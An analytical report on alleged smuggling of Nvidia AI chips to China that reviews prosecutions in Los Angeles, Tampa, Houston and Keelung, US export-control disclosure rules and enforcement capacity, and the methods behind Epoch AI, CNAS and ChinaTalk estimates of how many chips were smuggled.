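Payment records are central to the case against ALX Solutions, a Californian company that named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients of its shipments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, none of these forwarders paid ALX. Companies in Hong Kong and China did, including a Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. Export records showed at least 21 shipments to forwarders. Agents then searched ALX's office and seized two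 phones, which allegedly held messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

Export records show where a suspect shipment went first, and payments suggest who wanted it. Messages are the most important evidence of intent, because a careless exporter could have left the same export and payment records.

The Sun Malaysia reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024. One 2023 invoice was for $28,453,855, and American officials could not find the customer at its address in Singapore. At an assumed $30,000 each, 200 H100s would cost $6 million, while the invoice would cover about 950. Either ALX bought far more than 200 chips, or the invoice included other goods or an inflated price. An auditor would need the packing list to work out how many chips the invoice covered.

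The chips in the Tampa case are easier to count. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two exports between October 2024 and January 2025 took 400 A100s to China. Investigators disrupted two more exports, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

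Prosecutors say Janford Realtor never took part in a real estate transaction. They also cite false contracts, the lack of any licence application, and $3.89 million in transfers from China. If all that money paid for the A100s, the price was about $9,700 per chip, which is plausible for an older model. Fortune (2025) adds that the defendants allegedly found customers in China first and then ordered the chips through Janford and another American company. That sequence makes it harder to argue that the chips were bought for legitimate purposes and diverted later. FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that one defendant tried to rename Janford "Janford AI Solutions Realty".

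The Houston case is the only one of the three whose announcement included a guilty plea. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million from China.

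Counting the headline figure of $160 million as smuggled chips would overstate what reached China by a factor of about three. Court documents cited by Covering Katy, a local news site, show that Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina but paid only $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, or some 1,700 chips at $30,000 each.

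Houston prosecutors announced the seizure of more than $50 million in chips, while U.S. Department of Justice headquarters described the seized assets as Nvidia technology and cash. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the chips came from Hao Global. But if the company paid for $53 million worth of chips and $50 million worth reached China, it had few left to seize, unless its supplier also shipped chips on credit. Much of what officials seized probably came from other parts of the network.

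Two other men face charges in the Houston investigation. One allegedly ran the relabelling in American warehouses. The other is the chief executive of a Virginia company with a Chinese parent. He allegedly agreed to instruct inspectors not to say that the goods were going to China, and allegedly discussed a false story to get detained equipment released. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) complaint against him is based on the sworn statement of a Commerce Department special agent. The Wire China reports that both men pleaded not guilty.

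### Keelung and the 130 servers

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung announced charges over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Taipei Times (2026) reports that false end-user documents said all of the servers would be used in a rented facility in Taiwan. Prosecutors say 74 reached Chinese customers, some directly and others through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officials noticed irregularities and stopped the other 56, which were supposedly going to a company in Japan. Each server holds eight chips, so 592 chips were allegedly delivered and 448 were stopped.

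Prosecutors in Taiwan charged eight people with forgery and breach of trust, including one employee of Nvidia's Taiwanese unit and two employees of Super Micro's. They charged a ninth person over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. They did not charge Nvidia or Super Micro (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*).

The sale should have triggered a visit, because staff had to check a client's site in person if the client bought more than eight high-end servers, according to a prosecutors' document cited by PBS News. But the defendants allegedly rented a room, so a visitor might have found a genuine leased room. Checking the servers after installation would have been a better test, especially with a second visit a month later.

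| Case | Stopped or seized | Alleged to have arrived in China | Admitted | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Two phones; no chips mentioned | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips | Nothing when charged | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Tampa | 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s | 400 A100s | Nothing when charged | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Houston | More than $50 million in chips and cash | About $50 million worth, by prosecutors' estimate | Illegal exports, by Hsu and Hao Global | Two guilty pleas; two men pleaded not guilty |
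| Keelung | 56 B300 servers | 74 B300 servers | Nothing when charged | Nine people charged, August 2026 |

The Houston pleas establish that illegal exports took place, but the figure for arrivals is still an estimate by prosecutors. The Los Angeles case is separate from the one in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), which concerns another company near the city. Someone tallying cases could mistakenly combine the two.

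Adding up the values from different cases produces a figure with no clear meaning. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reaches about $974 million for four US cases by combining $510 million in Super Micro servers allegedly sent to China, $300 million in the newer California case, $160 million in completed and attempted exports in the Houston case, and $3.89 million in payments in the Tampa case.

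### Rulings on evidence

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the five prosecutions it reviewed had produced guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence, but it does not name the case with the excluded evidence. A court may exclude evidence that investigators obtained unlawfully or that would be unfair to use, even if the evidence is accurate. The ruling could cause a prosecution to fail, but an auditor who lawfully has the same shipping record can still use it to trace a chip.

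On the day prosecutors announced the Houston case, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of H200s, the same model the defendants face charges over exporting. Judge Kenneth Hoyt later ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House material on the policy. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* described the order as treating a president as part of the prosecution team. A former export control prosecutor suggested that a Commerce Department licensing officer might have to testify that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time.

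Hoyt reversed himself in June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The policy change did not legalise earlier exports, but jurors may find it harder to see the danger in a chip that the government now licenses for sale to China.

### Disclosure and rewards

A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS under section 764.5 of the EAR. For a significant violation, it sends an initial notice and then normally has 180 days to supply a full account. The report earns credit only if BIS receives it before the government learns much the same information from another source, such as a news story, and opens an inquiry.

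The credit is large. BIS's guidelines set a starting figure, which it then adjusts for matters such as cooperation and past conduct:

| Type of case | Starting figure with disclosure | Starting figure without disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the transaction value |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

For an illegal sale worth $20 million, the starting penalty in a non-egregious case would be up to $10 million if the company disclosed the sale and up to $20 million if it did not. In an egregious case, the starting penalty would be up to $20 million with disclosure and up to $40 million without it. Since April 2023, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can increase the penalty for a company that investigates, finds such a violation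 and does not report it.

Disclosure is risky because the company gives the government evidence against itself, and a report to BIS does not prevent a criminal case. Under a separate Justice Department policy, a company that reports to prosecutors promptly, cooperates and repairs the damage has a good chance of avoiding prosecution. After discovering a diversion, the seller also has to stop servicing the chips, because the EAR forbid anyone to service an item if they know a violation has occurred in connection with it. The seller can ask BIS for permission to continue.

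A company can also report someone else. If its tip leads to an enforcement action, BIS may count that in the company's favour in any later case against it. A server maker that turns down a suspicious order therefore has some reason to tell BIS before the buyer tries a competitor.

BIS has lacked its own programme to reward individuals who report export control violations. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected in cases above $1 million, but its programme covers money laundering and sanctions violations. An employee who reports smuggled chips might qualify if the payments for them involved such a violation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the Senate in April 2025, would create a programme for export controls with awards in the same range.

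On a penalty as large as Applied Materials', such an award would be $25 million to $76 million, enough to tempt a well-paid executive. But a front company may have no assets to collect. Dennis quotes the US attorney in Houston, who said Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources". A warehouse worker who exposed a company like that might receive nothing, unless the information also led to a penalty against a large seller or a bank. The bill would probably bring out more evidence about established companies than about the fronts that buy from them.

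### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia has not faced charges in any of these cases. The dispute is whether it received evidence of diversion and kept selling to the people involved. In October, Dent (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence. Such gaps are weaker evidence than an ignored warning, because they may show only that the company failed to look.

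According to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), a reprint of an NBC News report, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists wrote to the Justice Department on November 17. They asked it to examine whether Nvidia kept selling to customers or middlemen after it had evidence against them, or "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI policy, organised the letter, and the signatories include a former CIA inspector general. The letter relies mainly on a pattern of smuggling cases, which is a reason to investigate but does not establish what anyone at Nvidia knew.

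The Justice Department replied that it doesn't discuss whether investigations exist and that any it conducts are based on evidence. A person familiar with the matter told NBC that Nvidia itself was not the target of an existing national security investigation.

Nvidia has changed its public position on diversion. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. A year later a spokesperson told Gerut that the company's due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, and called diversion "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia does not service diverted systems. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* reported that, at the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang said he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled and apologised for falling short of company standards. He maintained that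 Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

Huang's two statements can both be honest, since he may have learned of smuggling later. To test them, an investigator would record for each customer when Nvidia or a partner received a warning, who read it, and what shipped afterwards. Megaspeed is an obvious customer to check, because Nvidia stopped selling to it only in June 2025, after investigators had asked for its records. On December 8, prosecutors unsealed an indictment that accuses a Chinese executive of diverting servers on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Evidence from that case could help establish when the warnings and shipments occurred.

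It is harder to find out who knew about a diversion in a company with thousands of employees. American courts usually treat what employees learn and do in their jobs as the company's own knowledge and conduct, if the employees act at least partly for its benefit. In Keelung, however, prosecutors described Nvidia's and Super Micro's controls as rigorous and charged the defendants with breach of trust, which fits employees who deceived their employers. If that account is right, an Nvidia employee knew about the scheme but the company's compliance staff did not. Nvidia would have a stronger defence if a single salesperson had been dishonest than if colleagues had raised doubts and a manager had let the sale go ahead.

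Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls on the day of the experts' letter, and on November 30 the company announced a new compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes. Reporting directly to the board should help the officer in disagreements with the sales team, but the authority to stop a large order before it ships will matter more. Outsiders will find it difficult to judge whether the officer has that authority until an order needs to be stopped.

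### How much BIS can detect

In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported accusations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed investigations. One source said cases "died inside Commerce", and CBS says department investigators turned to the FBI. When asked about Nvidia's contact with its investigators, BIS said it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". CBS reports that Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17.

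The accusation comes from unnamed insiders, who may know a great deal but may also be biased by disagreements with their managers. Work with the FBI is weak evidence by itself, since the two agencies also investigated the Los Angeles and Houston cases together. Better evidence would be a dated subpoena request or referral to prosecutors that a superior refused, along with the reason. The reason matters because superiors sometimes stop cases that are weak. If they stopped strong ones, the number of prosecutions reflects decisions in Washington as much as the amount of smuggling.

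BIS is small for the job, even with full support from its leaders. Gerut reports that an extra $44 million from Congress brought its 2026 budget to about $235 million, less than the value of the servers in the newer California case. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. That would double the workforce, so BIS now has roughly 540 positions. Many of its staff process licences or write rules, and its investigators cover all controlled goods, including the cheap chips found in Russian missiles.

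BIS could complete at most about six AI chip cases a year if 200 of its 540 staff were investigators, a quarter of those worked on AI chips, and each case occupied four people for two years. This is close to the public record. Prosecutors brought at least six US cases over AI chips between August 2025 and October 2026, with help from other agencies. Doubling the staff might raise BIS's capacity to a dozen cases a year, though not immediately, because new agents need training and most investigations take years.

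A dozen cases could still matter if they involved enough chips. One case against a large reseller might account for more chips than ten against companies like Janford, whose 400 A100s had the computing power of only about 126 H100s. The planned export control officers in Taiwan and Finland should also help, because an officer in Taipei can visit server makers and work with the customs service that stopped the 56 servers at Keelung.

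More American investigators will help less against schemes that involve nobody in the United States. Every US case described here had at least one defendant who lived or worked in the United States, where agents could search an office or make an arrest. Agents may never be able to do either when a Malaysian reseller buys from a Taiwanese manufacturer and is paid through a bank in Hong Kong. Prosecutions therefore reveal most about schemes that involve someone in the United States, and BIS could double its convictions without finding many of the schemes that don't.

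## Estimating how many chips are untracked

Investigators find only some diverted chips, so analysts have to estimate the total. In the most detailed public attempt, *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers it 90 per cent likely that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

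### Three ways to estimate a hidden total

One method is to count the chips in known cases and scale up the total. If investigators and reporters have found 100,000 chips, and they find about a quarter of what smugglers move, the total is about 400,000. This method uses the best documents available, such as indictments, but someone has to guess the share found. It can also miss whole types of scheme, such as those that involve nobody in the United States.

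An analyst can instead estimate the size of the resale market inside China by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. This method doesn't require knowing how the chips left the legal supply chain. But it misses buyers who arrange their own imports, and it counts a chip twice if one vendor sells it to another. It also relies on what traders advertise online and tell reporters.

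The third method subtracts the chips with known owners from all the chips that manufacturers have made. The remainder includes smuggled chips, but also broken chips, chips in warehouses, and chips owned by universities, governments and small cloud companies that have not disclosed their holdings.

When an analyst estimates untracked chips by subtracting known holdings from the total, a small mistake about one large owner can make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 15 correction to its ownership data, which had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other". The mistake had inflated "Other" by around 1 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China. That median is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so an analyst would have to know everyone else's holdings very precisely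 to detect smuggled chips by subtraction.

Sales figures by country can also be misleading. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, notes that Singapore provided 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and argues that Singapore and its neighbours are unlikely to have needed so many chips. But Nvidia reports this revenue by where it sends the invoice, and it said in its annual report that less than 2 per cent of its revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore. Subtracting local demand from the invoiced sales would therefore count many chips as missing that were never shipped to Singapore.

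### The cases in Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI uses the first two methods and combines the results. For the scaling method, it lists 12 cases from indictments and press investigations:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
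| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| A Shenzhen merchant and a student | 66 | 21 |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Epoch AI leaves out smuggling attempts that are known to have failed. For Janford, it counts only the 400 A100s that prosecutors say reached China, not the two shipments that investigators stopped. It also counts far fewer chips for Hao Global than the company tried to buy.

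Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 89 per cent of the computing power in the table, so the other ten entries have little effect on the total. A mistake about the chip models in those two cases could have a larger effect. Epoch AI assumes that half of the Super Micro chips and 80 per cent of the Megaspeed chips were B200s, and its totals imply that a B200 equals about 2.5 H100s. Using the ratio of about 2.3 given by the TPP figures would lower the total by some 20,000 H100-equivalents, more than the Aperia and Li Ming entries combined.

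Several of the chip counts are estimated from dollar values. For example, prosecutors described the Super Micro servers as worth $2.5 billion, and a count of 80,000 chips implies a price of $31,250 each. If the true average price was $40,000, the same money would have bought 62,500 chips.

### From alleged chips to smuggled chips

Epoch AI reduces the alleged total in two ways. It applies a general discount for false or overstated reports, assuming that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, with a 90 per cent interval of 61 to 94 per cent. It also allows for doubts about particular cases. For Super Micro, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there, although it also alleges that most of the servers went there. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of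 the 50,000 chips were diverted.

It then divides by the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has come to light. In simplified form:

smuggled total = alleged quantity × share that arrived ÷ detection rate

Applying only the general discount of 20 per cent to the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents leaves about 226,000. An estimate closer to the model also uses the midpoints for the two big cases, counting 75 per cent of the Super Micro total and half of Megaspeed's. That leaves about 191,000 before the general discount and 153,000 after it, or 54 per cent of the alleged quantity.

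| Detection rate | If 80% arrived | If 54% arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate from the case list has a median of about 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 54 per cent column is reasonably close to all three numbers. The 80 per cent column is much too high at 25 per cent detection because it gives the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases the same certainty as the smaller ones.

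Even the better version of the simplified sum gives 612,000, compared with Epoch AI's 530,000. The simplified sum uses one value for each input. Epoch AI instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median of those totals depends on how each input's values are distributed across its range, as well as on the range's midpoint.

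The detection rate may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's main text gives a median of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives a median of 24.5 per cent and a range of 10 to 60 per cent. The footnote's figures are consistent with a lognormal distribution, the skewed shape that Epoch AI uses for its vendor counts. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, and √(10 × 60) is about 24.5. For a range of 10 to 80 per cent, the same formula gives a median of about 28 per cent, which would lower the simplified total to about 540,000. That is close to the published median, but it could be a coincidence.

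The choice between a 60 and an 80 per cent detection rate mostly affects the low end of the estimate. With 153,000 chips' worth of confirmed arrivals, the total is 255,000 at 60 per cent and 191,000 at 80 per cent.

Small differences in the detection rate matter much more at the high end of the estimate, where the rate is low. Lowering the rate from 10 to 9 per cent adds 170,000 H100-equivalents to the total, while lowering it from 80 to 79 per cent adds about 2,400.

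Scaling also magnifies mistakes in the cases. At 25 per cent detection, each chip wrongly included adds four chips to the total. If all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips turned out to be in a warehouse in Malaysia, removing that case would lower the simplified estimate by about 178,000 H100-equivalents, to 434,000.

### Detection rates borrowed from other crimes

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI relied partly on research that put detection rates at 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than the drug trade because, like chip smuggling, they involve false business records. It also argues that one discovery can expose years of earlier shipments, so investigators can detect much more smuggling than they stop.

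The argument about earlier shipments is sensible, and the Super Micro case seems to fit it. But tax authorities can audit randomly chosen taxpayers to learn how much evasion their ordinary checks miss. Export officials have no such random checks on chip buyers, so the 25 per cent figure is a guess by analogy.

The share of smuggling schemes detected can also differ greatly from the share of chips detected. Suppose there are ten schemes, one with 80,000 chips and nine with 2,000 each. If investigators find only the biggest, they have detected 10 per cent of the schemes but 82 per cent of the chips. If they find only the nine small ones, the figures are 90 and 18 per cent. A detection rate from research on how many fraudulent companies get caught could therefore be badly wrong when applied to computing power.

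Large schemes are probably easier to find, because they need more buildings, money and people. That would make the true detection rate higher than 25 per cent and the total lower. But cases can take years to become public. Epoch AI notes that in the Super Micro case, the indictment came long after BIS placed a hold on shipments to the buyer. Chips smuggled in late 2025 had only a few months to come to light before Epoch AI published its estimate, so their detection rate could be well below that for 2024.

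### What the resale market reveals

In July 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips in China and spoke to 25 of them. Many said they got dozens of chips a month. The next month, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11 vendors. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

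Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites themselves: Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao. They found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where Baidu sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Multiplying gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips,

or about 100,000 as of December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake or for counterfeit goods, and sellers of large quantities probably negotiate in private. Several middlemen might also advertise the same stock. The listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

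The most valuable evidence from 2025 is a July *Financial Times* investigation, which estimated that distributors had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes the investigation's sources as sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. The distributors came from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces and sold B200s, H100s and H200s, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a copy of the newspaper's report.

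Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $41,700 per chip. It says chips on this market can cost 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. An analyst who used the manufacturer's price would therefore overestimate the number of chips sold.

One company, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million of the sales. That is about 9,600 chips in three months, or 38,000 a year at the same pace. Epoch AI therefore raised its ceiling for a single vendor to 40,000 chips a year for that period.

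### Vendors times volume

For 2024, Epoch AI uses the CNAS range of 38 to 150 vendors, which Grunewald and Fist got by roughly halving and doubling the number journalists had found. For 2025, when reporters published less about vendor numbers, it uses a wider range of 20 to 200. It also mostly follows CNAS in assuming that a vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, or 17 to 1,000 a month.

The lognormal midpoints for 2024 are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors (90 per cent interval: 57 to 96 per cent), so dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 144,000 smuggled chips. The actual model gives more weight to a few very large vendors, which raise the average well above the midpoint.

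The volume per vendor is the most doubtful figure. Grunewald and Fist found that news reports implied an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips a year, about a tenth of the CNAS median. Grunewald and Fist set the top of the range much higher because the press had also reported single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but they acknowledge that journalists are more likely to write about an order for 2,400 chips than one for 20.

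Vendors' sales also rise and fall together, since a new export rule or a police raid affects them all. Epoch AI's simulation therefore varies sales across the whole market as well as at each vendor. If it treated the vendors as independent, high sales at some would largely offset low sales at others, and the total would look more certain than it is.

The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Reported sales support only part of this. Even if the pace the *Financial Times* found had lasted all year, it would have come to about 96,000 chips, while Epoch AI's final estimate for 2025 is 280,000. The rest has to come from sales that reporters did not see.

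Some buyers may never appear in a count of chip vendors. According to Chinese financing papers described in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the AI company Moonshot rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor reportedly owns the servers, having bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the papers. A search for shops that sell AI chips would probably miss both the distributor and the subsidiary.

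### Why averaging raises the median

Epoch AI combines its two results by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the one from known cases. That result has a median of 530,000, and the other has a median of 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, which is above the midpoint of 615,000 even though the lower result gets more weight.

This happens because both ranges have a long tail of high values. As a small example, suppose two models each give 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million, with equal probability. Each has a median of 500,000. There are nine equally likely pairs, and their averages, in thousands, are

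200, 350, 350, 500, 600, 600, 750, 750 and 1,000.

The median is now 600,000, though neither model has changed. The average is high if the draw from either model is high, because a very high draw raises the average more than a low one can lower it.

Averaging also narrows the range. In the example, the chance of getting 200,000 falls from one in three to one in nine. In Epoch AI's results, the low end of the combined interval is 290,000, higher than the low end from either method. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated.

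Epoch AI could instead have treated the two models as alternatives and drawn each simulated total from one or the other. The median would then have been between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval wider. That seems to describe the uncertainty better, since two estimates of the same quantity can't both be right when one is 300,000 and the other is 1.5 million.

### How the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates compare

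Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with an interval from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. In October 2023, the same two researchers had expected that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, and gave even odds that a concerted effort would exceed 12,500 in 2024 (CNAS 2023). They raised their median about elevenfold because of press reports published in 2024.

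Besides small vendors, Grunewald and Fist's model includes cloud companies that serve as fronts. They assume that one to ten of these front companies operate in South and Southeast Asia, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. This route alone could therefore account for 4,000 to 990,000 diverted chips a year. They consider it 75 per cent likely that small vendors were the only major route in 2024, 20 per cent likely that both routes were in use, and 5 per cent likely that the whole framework is wrong. They concede that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed rather than on how it could fail.

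*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by an analyst at the Chinese-technology publication ChinaTalk, estimates a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, with an interval of 193,500 to about 1.3 million. The total is the sum of the CNAS median for 2024 and the analyst's own simulated median of 312,000 for 2025.

Epoch AI sets the estimates side by side, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

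| Period and unit | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
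| Both years, chips | Combined: 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Over both years, Epoch AI's chip count is 23 per cent higher than the combined figure from the other two, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47 per cent higher. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which chip models the smugglers moved. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s in 2024, and more Blackwells in 2025.

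ChinaTalk also treats the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as 140,000 H100-equivalents, reasoning that smugglers prefer the best chips. But CNAS assumed that about a third of them were A100s, each equivalent to less than a third of an H100. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents, and using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000.

### Shared evidence

The three medians for smuggled chips are fairly close, but the estimates have too much in common to confirm one another:

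| Evidence | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vendors in 2024 | Built its range from press reports and its own search | Takes the CNAS result | Uses the CNAS range |
| Sales per vendor | Built its range from press reports | Takes the CNAS result for 2024 | Mostly uses the CNAS range |
| *Financial Times* report of $1 billion | Published too early to use it | Uses it for 2025 | Uses it for 2025 |
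| Super Micro charges | Published too early to use them | Raised its 2025 median | Its largest case |
| Conversion to H100-equivalents | Counts chips | Uses Epoch AI's method | Its own method |

If the *Wall Street Journal* counted the same trader under several names, all three totals are too high. The researchers also read one another's work, and Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst for their feedback. Such feedback can correct mistakes, but it makes the estimates less independent.

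When the Super Micro charges became public, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. A case that large should change the estimate, but an estimate this sensitive to a single case may well change again when another is announced.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all, including chips they rent abroad. In the one check that looks independent, a colleague reached nearly the same total by working out how much computing power China's AI models would need. This agreement supports the total but provides little evidence about smuggled chips, which make up only 16 per cent of it. If the true smuggled quantity were 200,000, the total would still be about 2.6 million, and an estimate based on the needs of AI models is too rough to detect the difference.

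The two halves of Epoch AI's model also overlap. Leslie Zhou, William, Mike and the two smallest sellers appear in both the case list and the resale evidence, and together account for about 9,300 chips. Epoch AI averages the two halves rather than adding them, so these chips don't directly inflate the total, but they do make the two halves more likely to agree. The billion dollars of sales in the *Financial Times* report may create a larger overlap. Super Micro servers were popular with the traders in that report, which covers some of the same months in which prosecutors say $510 million worth of the company's servers reached China. Epoch AI says it cannot tell how many servers are counted in both.

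A double count within the case list would matter more. One of the brokers told *The Information* that he got thousands of chips from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. If any of those chips are also part of the Super Micro case, the list counts them twice, and scaling at 25 per cent adds four chips to the estimate for each duplicate.

### Chips that left the seller but did not reach China

A chip can disappear from its declared destination without going to China. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent nearly 9,000 AI chips to Russia in six months. Those chips would count as diverted, but an estimate for China should exclude them.

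The Singapore cases are less clear. The Aperia and Li Ming entries in Epoch AI's list total $390 million, which matches the value of the transactions in Singapore's server fraud case. To prove that fraud, prosecutors have to show that the defendants lied about the servers' destination, but they don't have to show that any server reached China. Grunewald reports that Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

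Electricity demand provides some independent evidence in the Super Micro case. According to Grunewald, the servers went to a Bangkok company called OBON, and running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts. All of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred, so OBON probably wasn't using the servers in Thailand, though this doesn't show where they went.

Licensed chips can also be mistaken for smuggled ones. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into mainland China. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland since the United States began to allow the sales. These chips came after the period Epoch AI studied, and their sale to China was legal. Because each H200 equals one H100-equivalent, counting the Hong Kong stock as smuggled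 chips in China would nearly double Epoch AI's median.

### Newer evidence

Grunewald's November 2026 article includes an allegation larger than any on Epoch AI's list. He cites a report in *The Information*, sourced to two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. According to the report, Huang helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China.

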